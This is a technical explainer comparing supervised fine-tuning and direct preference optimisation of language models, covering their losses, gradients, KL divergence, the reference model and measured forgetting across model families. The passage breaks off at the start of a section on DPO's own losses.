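# How supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation change a pretrained model, and what overfitting does in each

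## What do the two methods do, and what counts as disturbed knowledge?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) further train a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. SFT trains the model to reproduce supplied answers, while DPO trains it to favour one answer over another. Developers use both to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and both change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned earlier. A common view is that DPO damages that earlier learning less than SFT does, and some reports add that even overfitting to preference data is mostly harmless. Both claims are hard to check without first establishing what each method optimises and what counts as damage.

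### From next-token prediction to preferences

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Log-probabilities are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

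Pretraining fits this distribution to a huge collection of documents. The loss, meaning the number that training drives down, is the negative log-probability of each token that actually came next, a definition given in the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background*, a chapter of an online textbook by Nathan Lambert. SFT keeps that loss and changes the text. Each item is now a prompt x with a target answer y, and only the answer counts:

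SFT loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here π is the model being trained, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. The loss is small when the model gives the target answer a high probability. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives an example of the effect of this training. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions follow that pattern. After SFT, it answers "The capital of France is Paris."

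DPO needs a pair of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (the chosen response) and one not (the rejected response). One invented item for each stage makes the difference plain:

| Stage | A training item | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The sentence "Paris, the capital of France, lies on the Seine." | The probability of every token |
| SFT | The question "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "The capital of France is Paris." | The probability of the answer's tokens |
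| DPO | The same question, with that answer as chosen and "France has many fine cities, one of them its capital." as rejected | How far the odds have shifted towards the chosen answer since training began |

The words "since training began" carry most of the weight in that last row. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced the method, compare the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. For any response, the log-ratio is the log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. The margin is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. Then:

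margin m = log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)]

DPO loss = −log σ(β · m)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (beta) is a setting the developer chooses. The loss falls as the margin grows.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.40, and that some training changes these to 0.24 and 0.30. The log-ratios are ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 and ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29, so the margin between them is about 0.47 nats. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693, its value at a margin of zero, to 0.670. The rejected answer is still more probable than the chosen one, but the pair counts as a success in DPO training accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. This accuracy therefore does not measure which answer the model is more likely to give.

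A small beta lets the model move further from its reference, because the margin m must be larger before the loss becomes small. For σ(β · m) to reach 0.9, β · m has to be about 2.2. At β = 0.5 that is a margin of 4.4 nats, an 81-fold change in the odds of chosen against rejected. At β = 0.1 it is 22 nats, a change of about 3.5 billion-fold, though spread over a hundred tokens this is only a factor of roughly 1.25 per token.

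### DPO usually comes second

The standard order is pretraining, then SFT, then DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as the stage that establishes instruction-following, which preference training then builds on. Rafailov and colleagues start DPO from the SFT model and also use that model as the reference. Where no SFT model exists, they first train the reference model to maximise the likelihood of the chosen responses, which is effectively SFT.

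The SFT stage starts with a model that responds to a question with more questions and produces one that answers and stops. The DPO stage starts with that improved model, so if it changes the model less than SFT did, part of the reason may be that less change was needed. Comparing the two stages of one pipeline therefore does not compare the methods from the same starting point. An ordinary DPO run also uses the SFT model as its reference, so staying close to the reference means staying close to a model that includes any losses from SFT.

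### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of distance between two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log P − log Q over outcomes drawn from P. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that, in practice, one samples text from the first model, computes its log-probability under both models, and averages the difference.

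The order of the two models makes a real difference. Suppose a base model π₀ ends a certain sentence with "sofa" half the time and "couch" the other half, and the tuned model π writes "sofa" 99% of the time. Then:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

If the tuned model assigned "couch" zero probability, KL(π₀ ‖ π) would be infinite, while KL(π ‖ π₀) would reach only ln 2, about 0.69. KL(π₀ ‖ π) therefore responds more strongly when the tuned model stops producing something the base model produced, which makes it the more natural measure of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses this direction, with prompts from the new task.

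Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from an older objective that maximises a reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where the divergence runs from the model being trained to the reference model. The finished loss has no KL term, and the penalty remains only in the log-ratios and in β. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the training data to the model, but that loss has no term for distance from the base model. Papers apply the labels "forward" and "reverse" to these divergences in different ways, so it is safer to write out the order.

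### Weights, outputs and abilities

People who call a model disturbed may mean that its weights have changed, that its output distribution has changed, or that it can no longer do something it used to do. A change can be large in one of these senses and small or absent in another. Doubling every weight in one linear layer and halving every weight in the linear layer that directly follows changes the weights a great deal and leaves the outputs exactly the same. But a small change to the weights behind the end-of-answer token could shorten every reply. A model that has learned to say "The capital of France is Paris" where it once produced more questions has a very different output distribution, yet it has lost nothing that anyone wanted. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own sampled answers, and found that the size and sparsity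 of weight changes predicted lost abilities poorly.

Most people care mainly about forgetting, which is the loss, after further training, of something the starting model could do or knew. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measure it as the average fall in accuracy over tasks other than the one in training. An average can hide losses that are offset by gains. If a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right before training and 80 after, but ten of them are different questions, the average fall is zero even though the model has lost ten correct answers. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count every question that goes from right to wrong. They also subtract the changes that guessing would produce, which can be a large correction. On a four-option test where a model scores 40% both before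 and after, their formula attributes right-to-wrong changes on 12% of all questions to chance.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider definition, counting any systematic drift from the starting model that harms its capabilities, its default behaviour or its reliability in carrying out instructions. It sorts 28 benchmarks into three groups, which cover what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how well it follows formats and protocols. This catches failures that a knowledge quiz would miss, such as a fall in accuracy outside English. But it also scores shorter replies and fewer bullet points as negative drift, although the paper notes that some such changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. A model that learned brevity from terse training answers has not forgotten how to write at length in the way it might forget a date.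 An average over all three groups mixes these kinds of change, so the first group's results are more informative about pretrained knowledge when read separately.

### Gone, or only out of reach?

Even a clear drop in a model's score on a knowledge test doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts or merely stopped producing them. Harmon and colleagues warn that their own measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

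Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built an experiment to tell the two apart. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. To find out whether the facts had survived, they retrained the damaged model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining did not contain. At the end of the training on new people it still got about 96% of those right. The facts were in the weights all along, and what had broken was the model's way of getting from a question to a stored fact. (The recovered score also rests on the stricter measure, an exact match of the answer, where the collapse shows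 up in the first token alone.)

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without retraining on them. Their model learned two sets of invented facts, then trained only on new facts whose answers resembled those of just one old set. Recall of the other old set collapsed, partly recovered, and then declined slowly. They trace the collapse to a shift that moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hides the facts but keeps them distinct from one another. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, and only this decline is a true loss. When the new answers resembled those of both old sets, recall declined slowly without collapsing first.

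Both experiments used artificial facts and supervised training, so they do not show how much of the loss in a real assistant is recoverable. They do show that a fall in benchmark scores can greatly overstate how much knowledge a model has lost. They also suggest an explanation for Thede and colleagues' finding that DPO after SFT can win back some lost scores. Preference pairs are unlikely to re-teach the particular facts and skills that went missing, so restored access seems to me the more likely explanation in most cases, though too simple to cover all of them.

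### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Overfitting means fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to unseen examples of the same task. In SFT, the model can memorise the wording of the training answers, so the loss on those answers keeps falling while the loss on held-out answers rises. In DPO, the margins on the training pairs keep growing while those on held-out pairs stall or shrink.

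Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the same course, describes it as real improvement on a stand-in measure that no longer matches the true goal. For example, if the people who label preference pairs tend to pick the longer answer, a model trained on their choices may learn to write at length. It will do well on held-out pairs from the same labellers, so by the usual test it has not overfitted, but its answers may still be getting worse. Detecting this requires an independent judgement of quality. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term more loosely in its chapter on regularisation, where it also covers a drop in performance outside the training distribution, which is close to forgetting. Overfitting, over-optimisation and forgetting are worth keeping separate, since a model could memorise its preference pairs without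 losing any facts it had learned before.

### What a fair test has to separate

This report examines the claims that DPO disturbs what a model learned in pretraining less than SFT does, and that overfitting to preference data does little harm. Thede and colleagues state the first claim directly, calling preference optimisation the more conservative of the two methods. Such a finding is about the methods themselves only if the effect of the loss can be separated from the effects of the data, the amount of training and the starting model.

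The claim is about the loss, but comparisons of SFT and DPO seldom change only the loss. SFT answers often come from people or other models, in a style the model in training would rarely produce. DPO pairs may be on-policy, meaning that the model in training (or, in looser usage, an earlier checkpoint of it) wrote them. A difference between the methods could then reflect how much the training text differed from what the model would write itself. In the main experiments of Thede and colleagues, the supervised mixture held 60,000 examples and the preference mixture 126,000, from different sources, so they added a control with matched training conditions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that the initial model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm, although he was comparing DPO with its own variants, not with SFT.

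The amount of training includes the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of steps. The RLHF Book gives the peak learning rate for OLMo 2, an open model, as 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Its successor, Olmo 3, used five to eight times that SFT rate. According to Lambert, DPO caught on only after people found that it needed surprisingly low rates. A much lower rate tends to change a model less, whatever the loss function. Shenfeld and colleagues account for this by training dozens of models per method under different settings and comparing them at equal performance on the new task. This is harder to do for SFT and DPO because SFT trains a model to reproduce answers and DPO trains it to rank them, so researchers have to choose a common measure of success.

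Both methods should start from the same model, and the choice of model affects what the results show. Running DPO directly on a pretrained model allows a clean comparison, but the procedure is unusual. Thede and colleagues start from models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, which is closer to how companies adapt models in practice. Their results are therefore evidence about what instruction-tuned models can lose, and only indirect evidence about what SFT or DPO would do to a model fresh from pretraining.

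## How does each training loss change the model's probabilities?

The best theoretical reason to expect DPO to disturb a model less than SFT is that DPO's ideal end point depends on the reference model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT ends at the distribution of the training answers, whatever the model produced before. DPO ideally ends at the reference model's distribution, with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its quality. A response that never appears in the SFT data therefore falls to zero probability under ideal SFT but keeps some of its original probability under ideal DPO. Real training reaches neither end point, and the difference is less clear in individual training steps.

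### Where the DPO loss comes from

The older objective behind DPO belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a reward model that gives every response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from the reference model. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is:

(average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

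Rafailov and colleagues solve this exactly. Dividing by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β, again over responses drawn from π. Now define a new distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best π is π*.

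Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Let A have a reward of 1 and the others 0, with β = 1. Before normalisation, A's weight rises to 0.4 · e ≈ 1.09 and the others stay the same. The total is then 1.69, so the new probabilities are about 0.64, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06. B, C and D have all shrunk by the same factor, and C is still twice as probable as D, because the optimum changes the odds between two responses only if their rewards differ.

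Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. The DPO derivation avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The derivation then needs an assumption about how people choose between answers. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward 1 higher for y₁ gives 73%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β · log Z(x) is in both rewards and cancels when they are subtracted. This leaves σ(β · m), where m is the margin. Replacing π* with the model being trained and taking the negative log gives the DPO loss, −log σ(β · m). Minimising this loss maximises the probability of the choices people made.

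The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the preference data cover the possible responses, and that the trained model can represent π*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two procedures are equivalent only under certain conditions. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) work out one set of conditions in *Differential Information*. DPO recovers the intended target when the chosen responses come from the reference model and the rejected ones come from a distribution that departs from the reference in the opposite direction to the target. They built artificial data of this kind for some targets sharper than the reference and some flatter, and DPO came closer to the target than four competing losses. The same loss can therefore concentrate a model's probability or spread it out, depending on the preference pairs.

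### One step of each loss

For the training itself, the gradient matters more than the optimum. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase it fastest, and training moves them the other way. With θ for the parameters, the two gradients are:

SFT: −∇_θ log π(y | x)

DPO: −β · σ(−β · m) · [∇_θ log π(chosen | x) − ∇_θ log π(rejected | x)]

The SFT gradient raises the probability of the target. The DPO gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it scales both effects by β and by a weight, σ(−β · m), where m is the margin. When the reference is a copy of the starting model, every margin is zero at first, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. The weight falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response more than the reference does, and rises towards 1 if the model shifts towards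 the rejected response instead.

This example assumes that training can freely adjust the logit of each of the four responses. A logit is a raw score, which the model turns into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Adding 0.6 to a logit therefore multiplies that response's odds against any unchanged response by e^0.6, or about 1.8. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) writes the SFT push on the logits as the target minus the current prediction. If A is the target, the push is (1, 0, 0, 0) − (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.6, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1). This lowers the logit of every other response, with larger drops for the more probable ones.

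For DPO, let A be the chosen response and B the rejected one, with β = 0.1. The chosen response contributes (1, 0, 0, 0) − π and the rejected one contributes (0, 1, 0, 0) − π. Subtracting the second from the first cancels π and leaves (1, −1, 0, 0). Multiplying this by β and the starting weight of one half gives a push of (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
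| SFT push on the logits | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Probability after the SFT step | 0.605 | 0.184 | 0.136 | 0.075 |
| DPO push on the logits | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability after the DPO step | 0.418 | 0.284 | 0.199 | 0.099 |
| Probability after a DPO step 12 times as large | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.168 | 0.084 |

After the SFT step, the odds of C against D have dropped from 2 to about 1.8, although the training item contained neither of them. After either DPO step, the odds are still exactly 2. C and D both lose some probability because the total must stay at 1, but each loses the same fraction. The core of the argument that DPO is gentler is that it changes the relative probability of two responses and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged.

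The small DPO step also looks gentler because it is smaller. In the last row of the table, A gets the same push as in SFT and ends at almost the same probability. C and D still keep more of their probability than under SFT, with C losing 16% instead of 32%. But B falls much further, and the total change is larger. KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence from the starting model to the trained one, is 0.117 nats for the large DPO step and 0.087 for SFT. This result depends on the pair. With D as the rejected response, the same push would give a divergence of only 0.070 nats, though A would then reach only 0.57. So DPO is more selective than SFT in this example, but it doesn't necessarily stay closer to the starting model.

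### Tokens in a shared opening

Real responses are sequences of tokens, and DPO is also selective within them. It trains only from the first token where the chosen and rejected responses differ, while SFT trains every token of the chosen response. For example, if the chosen response is "The capital of France is Paris" and the rejected one is "The capital of France is Lyon", the terms for "The capital of France is" are identical in both log-probabilities, because the prompt and the preceding words are the same. These terms therefore cancel in the margin and contribute nothing to the gradient.

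The cancellation stops at that word. If both responses continued with "which lies on a river", those words would follow different text, so the model would compute their probabilities separately and the terms would no longer match exactly. The result of the four-response example also applies only where the responses first differ. At later positions in the chosen response, the push in Ren and Sutherland's formulas has the same form as in SFT, with the written token pushed up and all its alternatives pushed down, but it is multiplied by β and the pair's weight. At later positions in the rejected response, these directions are reversed.

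How much of a pair cancels therefore depends on the data. DPO has very little to change when the two answers differ in one word, but answers by different writers may differ from the first word, in which case DPO trains every token of both. The two answers about Paris in the previous section, where the rejected one began "France has many fine cities", have no shared opening.

### Does a small beta mean small steps?

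In the table, the DPO push on A is a twelfth of the SFT push. But a small β mostly doesn't make DPO take smaller steps when the model is trained with Adam or a close relative of it, as most language models are. It would with plain gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient.

Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, then multiplies by the learning rate. If every gradient becomes c times as large, the numerator grows by a factor of c and the denominator by √(c²), so c cancels (Kingma and Ba, 2014, *Adam*). *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) notes that the size of an update under Adam therefore depends only on the learning rate, whereas under SGD it also depends on the size of the gradient. A β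 of 0.1 in front of the gradient is a constant factor, so it cancels in the same way.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that the size of the gradient at the first training step was proportional to β to within about 2%, over a twenty-fold range of β. As a result, under SGD the model hardly moved from its reference at the smallest values of β, although a smaller β is usually taken to let it move further. The final KL(π ‖ π_ref) peaked at 0.83 per token for β = 0.002 and was 0.54 for β = 0.01. The usual reading of β describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and SGD with a very small β doesn't get that far.

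Adam cancels this effect at ordinary settings. Its formula includes a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero, and β starts to matter again only when the gradients are small enough for that constant to make a difference. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, the step would shrink by half at a β of about 10⁻⁵ for one model and below 10⁻⁶ for another. Common values are thousands of times higher, between 0.01 and 0.2. The experiments used models of up to 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA, which adds small matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The exact thresholds could differ for other models or training methods, but the cancellation follows from Adam's formula and doesn't depend on model size.

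When DPO takes small steps, the learning rate is therefore a better explanation than β. Rafailov and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ as their default, a tenth of the SFT rate reported for OLMo 2, with RMSprop, which also divides the gradient by its recent size. When a shared opening makes most of a pair's gradient cancel, Adam scales up the smaller gradient that remains. The cancellation changes which parameters move and in which direction, but it does much less to limit how far they move.

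*Unit Scaling* (2023) states that Adam cancels a scale factor on the gradient only if the factor stays constant over all training steps and the small constant in Adam's denominator is zero. The DPO weight differs between pairs and changes during training. Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, so a pair with a weight of 0.1 still counts for a fifth as much as a pair with a weight of 0.5. If all the weights fall quickly, the running average of squared gradients falls more slowly, so the steps shrink for a while.

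### How soon does the weight fall?

The weight restrains DPO's updates. Rafailov and colleagues tested a simpler baseline, with no weight and no reference model, that just raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of dispreferred ones. They report that training with this baseline can make a model degenerate. On a summarisation task, the resulting model produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

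At β = 0.1, though, the brake comes on slowly. The weight is 0.38 at a margin of 5 nats and 0.27 at 10 nats, and it falls to 0.1 only at about 22. SFT also has a brake, since its push on the target is 1 minus the target's current probability. In the four-response example, the SFT push on A is down to 0.1 once A reaches a probability of 0.9. When repeated DPO steps have brought A to 0.9, the margin is only about 4 nats and the weight is still 0.40. By the time the weight is 0.1, A has a probability above 0.9999 and C is down to about eight in a million. (C is still exactly twice as probable as D, which by then is little comfort.)

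DPO looks better in this comparison when responses are long, because the 22 nats are spread over many tokens and DPO's gradient can shrink before the probability of any single token has changed much. SFT treats each token separately and keeps raising the target token's probability wherever it is still uncertain, which is a large share of positions in ordinary prose. A higher β also makes DPO's gradient shrink sooner.

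So the weight can limit how far DPO changes the probabilities of long responses, but at the usual β it does little to limit the change for short ones. The weight does not depend on how the probabilities of responses outside the pair have changed.

### What the reference model holds in place

The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and don't affect the direction of the gradient. They affect only the weight, which always lies between 0 and 1. The DPO gradient on a given pair can therefore shrink towards zero but never change sign. By contrast, the KL penalty in the objective DPO derives from grows as the model moves away from the reference, and can pull it back.

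In DPO, only disagreement in the data opposes a larger margin. Suppose people prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons and B to A in 27%. Pairs where A is chosen push the margin m of A over B up with weight σ(−β · m), and pairs where B is chosen push it down with weight σ(β · m). These forces balance when β · m is about 1, which at β = 0.1 is a margin of 10 nats, the value the Bradley–Terry model implies. If every comparison goes the same way, there is no balance point, and the loss keeps rewarding a larger margin.

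The DPO loss also depends only on the two responses in the pair. If the chosen and rejected responses lose the same amount of log-probability, the margin and the loss do not change. Suppose the probabilities in the four-response model moved to 0.004 for A, 0.003 for B, 0.99 for C and 0.003 for D. A and B have each lost 99% of their probability, so the margin is still zero and the DPO loss is still 0.693. Yet the model now produces C 99% of the time, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is about 1.5 nats. A KL penalty would increase because it averages over whatever the model now produces.

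DPO would not take this path if it could adjust the four logits freely, because the chosen response would then always gain probability. But in a neural network, chosen responses often lose probability during DPO. The reference model therefore directly constrains only one difference per training pair, not the rest of the distribution.

Kruzhilov shows experimentally that the loss is a poor guide to how far the model has moved from the reference. The loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so halving β and doubling the learning rate can produce a similar loss curve with larger margins. Two SGD runs on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, had nearly identical validation losses, but one model's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the other's. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, differed by about 14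 percentage points. On another dataset, the same setup produced a tenfold difference in KL divergence.

DPO does not have to move the model far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and plotted the reward of each run against KL(π ‖ π_ref). DPO produced a higher reward than reinforcement learning or SFT on the chosen responses at every level of divergence. But the pairs came from the reference model's own output, with six pairs for each of 25,000 review openings. They therefore covered much of what the model was likely to write, which is the most favourable case for a loss that constrains only the pairs.

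### What a reference does to the training pairs

The reference affects training only through the weight, which determines how much each pair counts. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a data weight adjuster. The reference is usually a copy of the starting model, so all pairs count equally at first. Pairs that the model learns quickly then lose weight, while harder pairs keep theirs.

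Because every pair starts with the same weight, part of DPO's training widens preferences the model already had. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the reference term essential because without it the loss could reward responses that were already likely before training. But if the starting model already favours the chosen response by 20 nats, the weight at β = 0.1 would be only 0.12 without the reference, and training would leave that preference largely unchanged. With the reference, the weight starts at 0.5, the same as for a pair the model ranks wrongly.

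The reverse happens when the reference model favours the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem premature satisfaction. In the paper's example, the reference favours the rejected response by 3 nats and training has reduced this to 1 nat. The rejected response is still nearly three times as probable as the chosen one, but the margin is already 2 nats, and at β = 1 the weight has dropped to 0.12. The paper found that the reference favours the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even when the reference has been through preference training. Its remedy is to treat the reference as neutral for such pairs, which improved scores on chat benchmarks by 41% on average relative to plain DPO.

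Their numerical example depends heavily on β. At the more usual value of 0.1, the same pair would have a weight of 0.45, and training would continue almost as before. But the reference model's preference between long responses can amount to tens of nats, and the effect would then be substantial even at β = 0.1. If the reference favoured the rejected response by 30 nats, the weight would fall to 0.1 while the model being trained still favoured that response by 8 nats. Yuan and colleagues treat this as a defect, and it probably is one for the quality of answers, but it is closer to a benefit for someone who wants to preserve the starting model, because DPO's updates shrink before they have reversed the model's original ranking.

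Pre-DPO uses the weighting deliberately. Pan and colleagues first train a model with DPO or with SimPO, a related method that has no reference model. They then retrain the starting model with DPO on the same pairs, using the finished model as the reference. This makes the weights unequal from the first step. At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin grew by 20 nats in the first run starts with a weight of 0.88, and a pair whose margin fell by 10 nats starts with 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model was able to learn in the first run and gives less weight to those that conflict with the rest. Pre-DPO raised scores on two chat benchmarks by about 2.5 points on average for Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion.

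In the second run, the starting model no longer appears in the loss. The reference is a model that has already moved away from it, yet training works slightly better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO works by anchoring a model to where it began. However, the benchmarks measured the quality of answers, and a model could improve on them while losing older knowledge. Pan and colleagues repeat a warning from SimPO's developers that training without any reference increases the risk of catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. The result and the warning can both be true if an ordinary reference limits forgetting by giving less weight to pairs whose probabilities have already moved a long way.

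### Other responses and other prompts

The four-response example unrealistically gives each response its own logit, so training can change the logits of A and B without changing those of C and D. This affects every conclusion drawn from the example. A language model computes all its logits, for all prompts, from the same parameters, so a step that raises A's logit also changes the logits of responses to unrelated questions.

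Ren and Sutherland break this spillover into parts. After one step on a training prompt, the change in the model's log-probabilities on some other prompt is approximately

−(learning rate) · 𝒜 · 𝒦 · 𝒢

Here 𝒢 is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which is the negative of the push from the example. 𝒦 measures how strongly a change in the logits for the training text carries over to the other text through the shared parameters. 𝒜 converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The paper's example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two look alike, but hardly affects pictures that look different.

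SFT and DPO differ in 𝒢. The factor 𝒦 depends on the network and the texts, and neither loss controls it. DPO has two such factors, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, and the total effect on any other text is the difference between their contributions. If C resembles B, the push against B also lowers the probability of C, and the odds of C against D do not stay at 2 to 1.

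The subtraction can also help DPO. Two answers to the same question usually share features such as language, topic and format, so their effects on unrelated text should partly cancel. SFT has no second answer to subtract, so the effects of whatever the training answer shares with other text carry over in full. This cancellation may be the most plausible way for the DPO loss itself to protect earlier knowledge, but it depends on chosen and rejected responses that resemble each other. It also depends on 𝒦 staying fairly stable during training, which Ren and Sutherland assume and check in their own experiments. Neither loss refers to prompts missing from the training data, so how well the cancellation works in a large model has to be tested.

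## Does DPO forget less when the two are measured side by side?

Thede and colleagues compared the two side by side and found that DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT. Relative to the model before training, scores fell by an average of about 12.7% after SFT and 2.5% after DPO. The gap is too large to be scoring noise, and it remained in a rerun with matched training settings. It is less clear how much of the gap reflects lost pretrained knowledge, because the average gives a lot of weight to how a model writes. Other work shows that how much a model forgets during SFT depends heavily on the settings used.

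### Seven models, trained for law and medicine

Three of the seven instruction-tuned models came from Qwen 3 (4, 14 and 80 billion parameters), two from Llama (8 and 70 billion) and two from Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion). Thede and colleagues adapted each one to law and, separately, to medicine, using SFT alone, DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO. Each stage was one pass through its data. About half of the SFT examples and 40% of the preference pairs came from law or medicine, and the rest were general material meant to preserve broad abilities.

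The researchers express every result as a percentage change from the original model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. This puts accuracy, refusal rates and reply lengths on one scale, but it makes the same loss look larger when the starting score is low. A loss of four points is −5% for a model that started at 80 and −20% for one that started at 20. A language model judged 14 of the 52 metrics. When the researchers tried other judges, the relative changes had a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points across judges, far less than the ten-point difference between SFT and DPO.

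### What SFT damaged

The average hides large differences between abilities and between model families. These are the changes after SFT on the legal data, averaged over model sizes:

| What the tests measured | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, maths and coding | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the points in a reference answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
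| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The first row is the closest to a measure of pretrained knowledge, but most of its decline came from maths and coding problems, so factual recall does not seem to have declined the most. Reasoning fell by 8.2% for Llama, mostly because of lower accuracy on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Llama also wrote 13.6% fewer reasoning steps. Reading comprehension and faithfulness to a supplied text hardly changed in any model family.

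The largest loss in competence was outside English. SFT cut Llama's multilingual scores by 29.4%, and Qwen's also fell, while Gemma's were largely unaffected. A developer could easily miss this kind of loss. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

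Some of the biggest falls may not be damage. To test how models handle incomplete requests, the researchers cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts, which removed the question, and counted how often the model attempted a response instead of refusing. After SFT, this rate fell by 54.9% for Gemma and 17.5% for Llama, but refusing may be sensible when the prompt contains no question. The 12.7% average also includes changes in length and formatting, so it doesn't mean the models lost that share of what they knew.

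The difference between model families is also hard to explain by the loss function alone. Llama, Gemma and Qwen were all trained on the same answers with the same SFT loss and learning rate, yet Qwen's replies barely got shorter, while Llama's and Gemma's shrank by more than a third. Something about the match between the training answers and the starting model must matter too.

### DPO had losses of its own

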